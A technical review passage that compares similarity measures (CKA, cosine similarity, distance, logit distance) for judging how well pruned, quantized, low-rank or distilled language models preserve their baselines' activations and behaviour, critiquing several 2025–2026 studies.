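Training time could explain why networks that resemble the baseline less score higher in these figures. As training continues, the networks get better at the tasks and their activations move away from the baseline's. If training time accounted for half the variance in CKA and half the variance in task scores, and nothing else connected the two, their correlation would still be −0.5.

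Comparing networks at the same training step would remove this effect. A rougher test is to rank the methods by the stacked deviations of their final checkpoints. Among the five low-rank methods, ReLoRA has the smallest deviation and the lowest average task score at all three sizes. CoLA and Fira have the largest deviations and the highest scores, although at 60M CoLA leads GaLore by only 0.03 points, and at 350M Fira ties with SLTrain for second place. So training time probably isn't the whole explanation.

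That still doesn't show that moving away from the baseline helps. ReLoRA lacked its usual first phase, which could explain its low scores. The other four methods' averages at 350M range only from 41.7 to 43.4, and each has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the limited number of test questions alone. CoLA scores 55.5 on one reading task, ReCoRD, where the baseline scores 45.4. Without that task, CoLA's lead over the baseline shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6, and Fira's average is slightly higher than CoLA's. Results would also vary between training runs, and one run per method isn't enough to estimate by how much.

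The 90 checkpoints include 15 from the full-rank baseline itself, which may also affect the correlations. If the study compared networks at the same step, each of these was compared with itself, giving a distance of 0 and a CKA of 1. A baseline that did poorly on the tasks would then make similarity to it look harmful. At 60M, the full-rank network has the lowest average task score of the six, 37.9, despite having the third-best perplexity. A better test would leave out the baseline's checkpoints and compare the rest within each training step.

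The correlations measure resemblance to one baseline network, which is not the best in the study. If Fira were the baseline, the networks most like it might well have the highest scores, and the correlation would then change sign. A negative correlation with CKA is therefore compatible with good networks resembling one another.

### Predicting performance from activations

Activation measures might still help predict performance when combined with the validation loss. Shivagunde and colleagues tested this with a linear regression that added eight features to the loss: the mean CKA, the mean distance, five measures of the rank and singular values of the weights or their updates, and the barrier between consecutive checkpoints. They then predicted the scores of networks left out of the fit, either all those of one size or all those trained with one method.

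| Predictor | Correlation, new size | Correlation, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight features | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

For a new size, the share of variance that corresponds to these correlations rises from 76% to 83%. This gain is useful but may be overstated. The eight features were chosen because their correlations with task performance had the same sign at all three sizes, so the selection used scores that the regression later had to predict. A fair test would choose the features again each time, without using the scores of the networks left out.

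The gain also doesn't show that comparing activations is worthwhile. The regression adds all eight features at once, so the improvement could come mainly from the six that need no baseline. Cosine similarity isn't among the eight. The features could also be tracking how far training has gone, so adding the training step to the regression would be a sensible check.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) casts more doubt on geometric measures of this kind. It examines the effective rank of a model's output matrix, along with other measures of that matrix and of the last layer's activations. Effective rank depended strongly on training choices such as batch size and weight decay, and none of the measures reliably predicted downstream performance. These measures describe a single network without comparing it to a baseline, so the result applies most directly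 to the rank features in the regression. But training choices could affect CKA and distance in the same way.

Resemblance to a full-rank network may not matter to someone who only wants a good small one. Janson and colleagues replaced every weight matrix outside the embeddings with low-rank factors and limited the size of each update to keep training stable. Their 454M-parameter network reached the same validation loss as a 780M-parameter dense network trained with the same amount of compute, although nothing in its training pushed its hidden states towards those of the dense network.

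## Models pruned or quantized after training

Pruned and quantized networks normally share coordinates with the baseline, so a low cosine similarity is much stronger evidence of damage in them than in networks trained separately. It is less clear how well each measure tracks the damage.

### Twelve pruned copies of GPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 small with twelve pruned copies. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, without retraining. They chose what to remove either at random, taking the same share from every layer, or by magnitude, taking the heads or neurons with the smallest weights anywhere in the model. The baseline had a perplexity of 11.5 on a set of simple short stories.

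| Removed | Perplexity | Cosine | CKA | CKA, layers 0–3 | CKA, layers 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of heads, magnitude | 23 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.848 |
| 30% of heads, random | 140 | 0.880 | 0.801 | 0.986 | 0.648 |
| 30% of neurons, magnitude | 75 | 0.856 | 0.698 | 0.946 | 0.508 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 102 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| 50% of heads, magnitude | 41 | 0.977 | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.773 |
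| 50% of heads, random | 141 | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.987 | 0.647 |
| 50% of neurons, magnitude | 262 | 0.813 | 0.577 | 0.900 | 0.366 |
| 50% of neurons, random | 300 | 0.897 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.520 |
| 70% of heads, magnitude | 84 | 0.957 | 0.851 | 0.979 | 0.608 |
| 70% of heads, random | 538 | 0.781 | 0.705 | 0.981 | 0.333 |
| 70% of neurons, magnitude | 18,934 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.906 | 0.267 |
| 70% of neurons, random | 1,126 | 0.850 | 0.646 | 0.970 | 0.260 |

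Cosine similarity and CKA give opposite rankings for random pruning at 70%. The neuron-pruned copy is closer to the baseline than the head-pruned copy by cosine similarity (0.850 against 0.781), but further from it by CKA (0.646 against 0.705). The neuron-pruned copy also has about twice the perplexity of the head-pruned copy.

The full table doesn't show that CKA is a better guide than cosine similarity, although that case suggests it is. The two measures order only 5 of the 66 pairs of copies differently. Perplexity gives the same order as CKA in three of these pairs and the same order as cosine in the other two. Over all twelve copies, the rank correlation with perplexity is −0.81 for cosine and −0.79 for CKA.

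Faumi and Sumanathilaka also comment on the gap between cosine (0.703) and CKA (0.500) when magnitude pruning removes 70% of the neurons. They suggest that the main directions of variation collapsed while the average direction partly survived. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a gap of that size can arise without any collapse. Suppose the hidden states have a mean of zero and compression turns each one into

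b_i = c · a_i + √(1 − c²) · e_i,

where e_i is an error that is unrelated to a_i but has the same covariance matrix Σ. The typical cosine is then about c. Both networks have covariance Σ, and the covariance between them is cΣ, so with many positions CKA is c². The square of 0.703 is 0.49, almost exactly the CKA in the table. The close match may be partly luck, since GPT-2's hidden states have a large mean and the scores are averages over layers. Subtracting the mean before computing the cosine, and comparing how many directions the activations use before and after pruning, would test the hypothesis properly.

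Averaging over layers also hides where the damage is. CKA stays at 0.90 or above in the first four layers of every copy, but ranges from 0.85 down to 0.26 in the last four. Errors stay in the residual stream, and each pruned layer adds more. But late-layer CKA is nearly the same for the two copies that lost 70% of their neurons, even though one has 17 times the perplexity of the other. Cosine similarity clearly separates those two copies.

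### A circuit with the wrong sign

The same study used the name task from the comparison with DistilGPT-2. The 26 attention heads most responsible for GPT-2's performance on this task include the name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. These heads add vectors to the residual stream, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured how much those vectors raise the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. In the baseline, the name movers contribute +3.58.

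After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the neurons, the attention heads contributed −1.10. They now attended to the wrong name, although pruning had not changed the heads. One of the main heads put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. The model chose the right name in 17.7% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the baseline and 50% for guessing.

This was hard to detect from perplexity. The copy with the reversed circuit had a perplexity of 75, about half that of the copy with 30% of its heads removed at random, which chose the right name 36.4% of the time. Cosine similarity and CKA were more useful, since both were lower for the copy with the reversed circuit than for any other copy pruned at 30%.

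The similarity measures didn't distinguish between kinds of damage, though. When magnitude pruning removed 50% and then 70% of the neurons, CKA fell further, from 0.698 to 0.577 and 0.500, but accuracy on the names rose to 33.7% and 42.2%. Accuracy rose because the model went from consistently choosing the wrong name to guessing. Across all twelve copies, the average advantage of the right name over the wrong one has a rank correlation of 0.43 with cosine and 0.47 with CKA. With so few copies, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

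Late-layer CKA did better on the other task from that comparison, which was to complete a range of years. At 30% pruning, accuracy was 66.1% for magnitude head pruning, 49.9% for random head pruning, 33.8% for random neuron pruning and 0.2% for magnitude neuron pruning. CKA in the last four layers gave the same order, but cosine similarity and CKA over the whole network both put random neuron pruning ahead of random head pruning.

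It is uncertain why the name circuit reversed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that magnitude pruning removes the largest neurons, which the attention heads need to find the right name. But they describe the method as removing the neurons with the smallest input weights. The circuit may instead have reversed because the method chose neurons across the whole model and took most of them from a few layers. Early-layer CKA is consistent with this, at 0.946 for magnitude pruning and 0.993 for random pruning.

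A sparse autoencoder trained on the baseline showed a larger difference, with a relative error at layer 1 of 0.44 on the baseline and 156 on the copy with the reversed circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka take this as a sign that the activations had collapsed into a few dimensions. A large drop in the length of the hidden states could also raise the relative error, because the autoencoder would still produce vectors of roughly the usual size. CKA would miss such a drop if it affected all positions equally, but comparing the norms of the two models' hidden states would show whether it had occurred.

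### High similarity with low accuracy

Similarity can also stay high while accuracy falls. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares pruned image classifiers with their originals. CKA often remained above 0.8 with 40% of the weights removed, while accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in vision transformers. Removing whole layers can have a similar effect. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that language models with half their layers removed answered at random but still had high CKA with the baseline's deep layers.

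Cosine similarity can stay high after pruning or quantization partly because small errors barely lower it. Under the approximation in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), an error perpendicular to the hidden state and 20% as long lowers the cosine only to about 0.98.

Some researchers combine several properties of the activations in one score. Shinde and Sharma (2026), in *Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?*, propose REPS, which has four components:

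- the effective rank of the activations
- the share of neurons that are still active
- how well the activations separate the classes
- how similarly the eigenvalues decay, meaning how quickly the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest

For compressed copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, REPS had a correlation of 0.988 with the drop in accuracy, compared with 0.141 for weight similarity. Weight similarity is a weak point of comparison, since small changes to weights can have very different effects on activations. Class separation is also closely related to accuracy in a classifier, so a strong correlation isn't surprising. A language model has no comparable small set of classes.

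REPS also measures something other than fidelity, because its four components summarize each network's activations as a whole, without matching them input by input. If a compressed classifier swapped the activations of two images of the same class, none of the components would change, but distance, cosine similarity and CKA all could.

### How rounding errors build up

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, and the resulting errors could grow steadily from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues tested this by rounding two versions of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, one trained and one with random weights. The rounded matrices were equally close to the originals in both versions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.996, but the relative error of the last hidden state was 6.7 times as large in the random network.

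The difference comes from how errors combine. If a layer receives an inherited error e and adds a new error u, the squared error after the layer is

‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2(e · u).

In the random network, the last term was close to zero. In the trained network it was usually negative, so the new error partly cancelled the inherited one. For example, an inherited error of (3, 0) and a new error of (−1, 2) add up to (2, 2), which is shorter than the inherited error. Over the first 48 of the 64 layers, this cancellation offset half the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused.

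Chen and colleagues then turned the new errors in layers 17 to 48 so that they no longer opposed the inherited ones, without changing their length. The final relative error rose 2.9-fold. (Their averages leave out about 0.28% of positions, where the norm changed drastically.)

In the trained model, the remaining error lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.43 points across six benchmarks, although it changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions.

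Errors of the same size can reduce a model's accuracy by different amounts. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) compares rounding the inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits with adding random noise of the same size. In Llama-3.2-3B, with its activations first rotated to spread out extreme values, the noise and the rounding gave the same perplexity. But the noise lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by 3.1 times as much as the rounding did.

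Without the rotation, real rounding errors can do more harm than equally large noise. A few extreme values make the rounding grid so coarse that most other values become zero, which damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt far more than the noise did. Distance can't distinguish these cases because it measures the size of the error but not its pattern.

### Comparing the measures on the same quantized models

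Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, come closest to testing distance, cosine and CKA side by side. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with quantized copies that use between 2 and 8 bits. They took the hidden states that the output matrix reads, after the final normalization, and divided the squared distance into length and direction errors for all positions together. The direction error depends on a pooled cosine,

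Ω = Σ_i (a_i · b_i) / (‖H_A‖_F ‖H_B‖_F),

which gives more weight to positions with long hidden states than the mean cosine does.

The table shows results for Llama on questions from MMLU. GGUF, GPTQ, INT8, FP4 and NF4 are quantization methods or formats. The relative distance can be calculated from the norms and Ω. The norm is the root mean square over positions, and its baseline value is 139.0.

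| Copy | Norm | Pooled cosine | Relative distance | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 139.2 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| INT8 | 139.1 | 0.988 | 0.15 | 0.027 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 140.4 | 0.977 | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 140.3 | 0.941 | 0.34 | 0.081 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 140.4 | 0.930 | 0.38 | 0.142 |
| FP4 | 138.1 | 0.920 | 0.40 | 0.131 |
| NF4 | 144.2 | 0.913 | 0.43 | 0.075 |
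| GGUF, 2-bit | 143.9 | 0.775 | 0.68 | 0.366 |

Distance and pooled cosine rank these copies identically, as expected when norms hardly change. Both distinguish light from heavy damage, but they are unreliable for copies that are close together. For example, NF4 is further from the baseline than GPTQ but changes the loss only about half as much. The final normalization removes most length errors that arise inside the network, so the stable norms are weak evidence about the size of those errors.

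CKA tracked the change in loss about as well as the measures that Lin and Sun derive from distance and direction. Over two models and five benchmarks, its average rank correlation with the change in loss was 0.899, compared with 0.875 to 0.906 for their measures, and none of the differences were statistically significant. CKA can therefore detect quantization damage, at least when the quantized copies range from nearly perfect to badly damaged.

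The distance had a small advantage when there was little text. In a separate test on Llama, Lin and Sun used eight examples per benchmark to predict the ranking by loss on 512. The distance reached a correlation of about 0.93, CKA reached 0.90, and the loss measured on the same eight examples reached 0.80. Each token gives thousands of activation values to compare but only one loss value.

Percentages of "drift" from different measures aren't directly comparable. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that quantizing 16 models to 8 bits caused an average drift of 1.4% by CKA and 5.3% by Procrustes distance. At 4 bits, the figures were 4.2% and 9.7%. A simple explanation for the gap is that for small errors, 1 − CKA grows with the square of the error, while Procrustes distance grows in proportion to it. Consistent with this, the CKA figure tripled between 8 and 4 bits while the Procrustes figure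 rose 1.8-fold, close to the square root of three. The paper suggests instead that Procrustes distance may be picking up harmless rotations, but the measure ignores rotations by definition.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), a pilot study of how models represent different emotions, found a much larger change. It measured the cosine distances between emotions in each model before and after 8-bit quantization. The correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 for Mistral 7B. Quantization may disturb fine distinctions between emotions more than the overall arrangement of the activations. However, the study extracted its vectors during text generation, so the two versions of each model may have been processing different text.

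### High CKA before distillation, lower CKA after it

*Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest case of CKA failing as a detector. Tu and colleagues rounded a model to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format in which every block of 16 values has its own scale, then trained it to recover its accuracy, using the original as the teacher. The usual training loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and they also tried adding a term that penalizes low CKA between matching layers.

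They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Nemotron 3 Nano, on competition mathematics (AIME25), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-D) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME25 | GPQA-D | LiveCodeBench | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 79.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rounded only | 62.9% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
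| Trained with KL | 68.5% | 59.5% | 57.9% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Trained with KL and CKA | 72.3% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, original | 89.1% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rounded only | 85.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Trained with KL | 87.9% | 72.7% | 68.9% | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| Trained with KL and CKA | 88.3% | 72.7% | 70.3% | 0.994 | 0.985 |

Rounding Qwen3-4B lowered its AIME25 accuracy by 16.7 points but left its average CKA with the original model at 1.00. Training on outputs alone then raised accuracy on all three benchmarks and lowered CKA. Of the three compressed copies, the one with the highest CKA was the least accurate.

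This doesn't contradict Lin and Sun's results. They ranked copies that differed only in how they were quantized, and measured damage by the loss on fixed text. Tu and colleagues compared quantized copies with copies that had also been trained further, which can change activations without harming the outputs. Tu and colleagues also tested long chains of reasoning, in which the model continues from its own earlier words. A small error at each token could cause a wrong step that affects everything after it, but CKA on a fixed text wouldn't show this.

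Tu and colleagues attribute the low CKA after KL training to shortcuts, meaning that the student reorganizes its hidden states superficially while still giving the right outputs. The scores alone don't establish this, because a few positions whose hidden states have very large norms can dominate CKA and could account for much of the drop. Computing the cosine similarity at each position, or recomputing CKA without the largest-norm vectors, would show whether most hidden states had changed.

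### CKA as a training target

Adding the CKA term raised Qwen3-4B's scores on all three benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.8 points over training with KL alone. It increased time per step by only 0.5% and memory use by 7%. The gains are modest, since AIME25 has 30 problems and 3.8 points is about one more problem solved.

For Nemotron, the benefit was smaller still. Last-layer CKA rose from 0.740 to 0.985, but accuracy improved by only 0.4 points on AIME25 and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, and did not improve on GPQA-D. So most of the mismatch that the term removed seems to have had little effect on these tasks. The high CKA of the resulting models is also weak evidence of fidelity, because they were trained to produce it.

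Tu and colleagues didn't compare CKA with a distance or cosine term, so their results suggest that matching hidden states is useful but don't show that CKA is the best way to do it. They argue that matching activations directly would be brittle because low-bit rounding changes their scale, and that CKA avoids this. But CKA ignores a change of scale only if it applies to all the activations equally, and NVFP4 scales each block of 16 values separately. CKA also ignores rotations, but this is of little use here because the student starts from the teacher's weights.

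Lin and Sun show that a cosine term can work as a training target in a related setting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and penalized 1 − Ω on 32 reference texts to keep the hidden states close to the original model's. The loss on five other benchmarks changed by an average of 0.843 nats without the penalty, 0.681 with it, and 0.764 with ordinary training on the same 32 texts. In three other combinations of model and task, where the hidden states had moved less, the penalty changed the result by less than 10% in either direction.

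CKA can also guide compression without any training. *CKA-Guided Modular Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) quantized each layer with several methods and kept the version whose output had the highest CKA with the baseline's. For Llama-3-8B, this gave a perplexity of 6.89 on WikiText-2, compared with 7.32 for the best of these methods used alone and 6.41 for the original model. This paper, too, did not compare choosing by CKA with choosing by distance or cosine similarity.

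Zhang and colleagues offer a repair experiment as further support for CKA. They took the layer with the lowest CKA score and fitted a linear map from its quantized outputs to the original ones, and both CKA and the model's performance improved. But the map was fitted by minimizing squared distance, so the experiment supports distance as a target at least as much as it supports CKA.

### Matching hidden states in smaller students

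Cosine similarity and distance require vectors of the same width, but a distilled student's hidden states may have fewer features than the teacher's. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching*, avoid this problem with the loss 1 − √CKA, which works for any pair of widths. They compared it with a loss that has no hidden-state term and with one that learns a linear projection from the student's width to the teacher's and minimizes the MSE between the projected states and the teacher's.

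The table shows results for students of BART on news summarization and students of mBART on English-to-Romanian translation. ROUGE-L and BLEU measure overlap with reference texts, and higher scores are better.

| Student | No hidden-state term | Projection and MSE | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 80M parameters (ROUGE-L) | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| BART, 239M (ROUGE-L) | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| mBART, 122M (BLEU) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
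| mBART, 300M (BLEU) | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

CKA gave the best result in every row, with the largest gains for the smallest students. For these students, using the projection was worse than using no hidden-state term.

This is better evidence for CKA as a training target than the NVFP4 study, because students in the same row have the same architecture. The comparison may still favour CKA because Dasgupta and Cohn added the loss terms together without weights. The CKA term can't exceed 1, but MSE has no upper limit and depends on the size of the teacher's activations, so it could have dominated the loss. Tuning the weight of each term separately would be a fairer test.

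The comparison with cosine is much less controlled. The students trained with a cosine loss were as wide as the teacher but had far fewer layers, and they started from weights copied from it. On English–Romanian translation, a cosine student with 319 million parameters scored 21.5, while the 300-million-parameter CKA student scored 26.3. However, the 300-million-parameter student scored 23.6 when trained without a hidden-state term, so almost half of the 4.8-point gap must come from something other than CKA, such as the student's shape or its additional pre-training.

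## Whether similar activations imply similar behaviour

Two networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden states, for example when one is a rotated version of the other. In the last layer, though, they can differ only in limited ways. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) set out these limits in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and then ask what happens when the outputs are close but not identical.

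### What identical outputs imply

Let a_i be the vector that the baseline's output matrix reads at position i, which is the hidden state after the final normalization. Let g_y be the row of the output matrix for token y. The token's score, or logit, is a_i · g_y, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Its denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so for any tokens y and z

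log( p_i(y) / p_i(z) ) = a_i · (g_y − g_z).

Let b_i and g'_y be the same vectors in the compressed network. If both networks give the same probabilities everywhere, then

a_i · (g_y − g_z) = b_i · (g'_y − g'_z).

Now fix z and choose d tokens y for which the differences g_y − g_z are linearly independent. Put these differences in the columns of a matrix G, and the compressed network's in G'. Then Gᵀa_i = G'ᵀb_i, so

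a_i = A b_i, with A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G'ᵀ.

The same matrix A works at every position, and it is invertible if the baseline's hidden states span all d dimensions. The result therefore requires both the hidden states and the differences between output vectors to span the whole space, a pair of conditions known as diversity. The second condition requires a vocabulary of more than d tokens. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768 in its smallest version. The two networks must also have the same width.

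An invertible linear map can stretch activations as well as rotate them. Suppose a network's final normalization multiplies the second feature by ten, and the output matrix divides the weights for that feature by ten. The predictions stay the same, but stretching one feature like this lowered CKA to 0.28 in the four-position example. Of the measures compared earlier, only CCA is unaffected by every invertible linear map. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee a small distance, a high cosine similarity or a high CKA, even in the last layer. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and extending it to them is an open problem.

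### Why a small KL divergence guarantees less

One might expect nearly identical outputs to imply nearly the same relationship, but with KL divergence as the measure of closeness, they don't. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes while no linear map brings their hidden states close together. The proof constructs such a pair:

1. In the first network, give all output vectors the same length ρ but different directions. Place each hidden state so that its direction is closest to the output vector of the correct token.
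2. In the second network, shuffle which token gets which direction, and move the hidden states with their tokens. Choose a shuffle that no linear map can undo.
3. Increase ρ in both networks and leave the hidden states where they are.

As ρ grows, both networks give almost all the probability to the correct token. They still rank different tokens second, but those tokens have so little probability that the difference barely affects the KL divergence. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation between the hidden states never exceeded 0.001.

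For example, suppose one network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.0018 nats, although their probabilities for each of the two unlikely tokens differ by a factor of nine. If both unlikely probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the KL divergence would also be a hundred times smaller, but they would still differ by a factor of nine.

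Nielsen and colleagues trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one, and between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers had nearly the same test loss, and the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1 nats, so the example shows that models with similar loss can arrange their clusters differently, but not that dissimilar hidden states can produce nearly identical outputs.

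### A guarantee from logits

A measure that gives unlikely tokens more weight does provide a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) subtract each network's average logit from its logits at every position, since adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the probabilities. The squared logit distance D² is the average over positions of the squared Euclidean distance between the two networks' resulting logit vectors. In the three-token example, D² is 9.7 and doesn't change when the unlikely probabilities shrink.

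Their main bound is

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (d·μ),

where μ is the variance of the baseline's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. The logits are a linear function of the hidden state, so if every direction of the hidden state affects them, another linear map can recover the hidden state from the logits. Errors in the logits cause the most trouble in directions that barely affect them, which is why μ is in the denominator.

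For example, if d = 4,096 and μ = 1, D² must be at most 410 to guarantee a mean correlation of 0.9. Over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this means a typical error of at most about 0.06 per logit.

KL divergence can bound the logit distance, but only if no token's probability falls below some positive number τ:

2·KL ≤ D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

The upper bound is too loose to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, and the factor in front of KL is then about 71 million. A KL of 0.01 nats would guarantee only that D² is below about 700,000. Real models give many tokens far less probability than 1/128,000, which makes the bound looser still.

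The 2026 paper also trained students to imitate a teacher that classifies synthetic images of birds. The teacher's last hidden states encoded both the class and an attribute such as crest colour. The paper then trained a new linear classifier to predict the attribute from each student's hidden states.

| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
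| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03, so the KL student lost almost all of this information while slightly beating the teacher at classification. But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of measure. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so the KL student might just have imitated its teacher less well. These hidden states had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested language models. Their theory does fit a result from Tu and colleagues, whose quantized reasoning models drifted from the originals in last-layer CKA when trained on KL alone.

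### Why a small mismatch can change behaviour

If two networks have identical hidden states at some layer, at every position, and all their later layers are identical too, their outputs must be identical. A compressed network usually fails the second condition because its later layers are compressed as well. A perfect match at layer 16 of 32 therefore shows only that the first 16 layers produce the same result as the baseline's on the text tested. A match after the final normalization is stronger evidence that the outputs match, because many compression methods leave the output matrix unchanged.

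A near match is harder to interpret, because the effect of an error depends on its direction and on the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose the last hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 64, and the output vectors of the two leading tokens are 1 apart. A relative error of 10% then has a length of 6.4. If its direction is random, it typically changes the gap by 6.4/√4,096, or 0.1, which can change the top token only when the two are nearly tied. If it points along the difference between the two output vectors, it changes the gap by 6.4, which can change the top token even when the gap is large.

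Compression can flip close decisions in search systems, which rank documents by comparing vectors. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that rounding weights to 4 bits changed the top result in 20% to 30% of cases. When the activations were also rounded to 8 bits, the top result tended to change less often where the results were better separated, with a rank correlation of −0.90 between the rate of change and a ratio that measures separation.

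When a model writes its own text, a small risk at each token can become a large risk over a whole answer. If compression had a 1% chance of causing a harmful change at each token, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

Highly similar activations on a set of questions don't guarantee similar answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from different families. Average CKA between pairs of models was 0.951 on questions they answered differently and 0.906 on questions they answered alike. Sample size may partly explain why the score was higher where answers differed, because the study used the uncorrected formula, which gives higher scores to smaller groups, on at most 800 questions. On five questions that every model answered correctly, CKA was 0.912. The result is still a reason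 not to infer agreement in answers from a CKA score, though it is weaker evidence about a copy made from the baseline's own weights, because these models were trained separately.

### Compressed models that invented steps

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, report a behavioural failure that standard checks can miss. They gave models two written procedures and asked for the exact steps of one of them. Each procedure had ten ordered steps plus one that depended on whether the system was in maintenance mode. They counted a step in the answer as invented if it was not one of the requested procedure's eleven steps, even if the model had copied it from the other procedure.

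The table compares SVD truncation with magnitude pruning at similar perplexities. Its last column gives the change from the uncompressed model, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to baseline | Change in invented steps per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SVD, gentle | 1.069 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral-7B | SVD, stronger | 1.201 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
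| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3-8B | SVD | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVD, gentle | 1.089 | +0.06 (0 to 0.17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVD, stronger | 1.290 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |

With Mistral, the lightly truncated model had lower perplexity than the pruned one, but it added almost two wrong steps per query while the pruned model added none. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure everything that matters for this task.

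Only the gently compressed Mistral model both met the perplexity limit and failed, so the paper's table doesn't support its broader claim that gently compressed models in all three families pass every check and then fail. The limit was 1.15 times the baseline, and the paper marks the Qwen model as within it even though that model was at 1.17. The gently truncated Llama model was within the limit but showed no clear increase in invented steps.

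Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the failure to the structure of the compression error. They measure how much of the squared weight error lies in its eight largest singular directions, and call an error coherent if the share is high. In Mistral, the share was 0.0080 for gentle SVD truncation and 0.0054 for pruning. Both are small, since an error spread evenly over 1,000 directions would also score 0.0080, and the SVD error is only somewhat more concentrated than the pruning error. A rule combining this share with the overall size of the error classified all six Mistral and Llama models correctly, but they chose its thresholds using the same six models. Strong enough quantization also caused invented steps, so the problem isn't unique to SVD.

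### What random inputs can't detect

The title's claim about fidelity is weaker than its claim about perplexity. Kennedy and Kennedy measured fidelity by feeding random Gaussian vectors to one weight matrix at a time and comparing the original and compressed outputs with CKA or cosine similarity. This method needs no text, but random vectors, unlike real activations, vary equally in all directions.

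Comparing activations on random inputs can be misleading. In the earlier example, the matrix has weights 4 and 1, and plain truncation keeps only the 4. With random inputs of equal variance, the original outputs have variances of 16 and 1, and CKA between the original and truncated outputs is 0.998. With the real inputs, the variances are 16 and 100, and CKA is only 0.16. Testing one matrix at a time also misses errors that build up across layers.

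A random-input test can also exaggerate damage by penalizing errors in directions that real activations never use. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained linear maps to predict a model's final output from an intermediate hidden state. For GPT-2 small, the best rank-64 approximation of the full-rank map kept only 59% of the squared size of what the map had learned. Yet a map trained at rank 64 had a KL divergence within 7% of the full-rank map's. Two matrices can differ considerably and still perform similarly on the activations the network produces.

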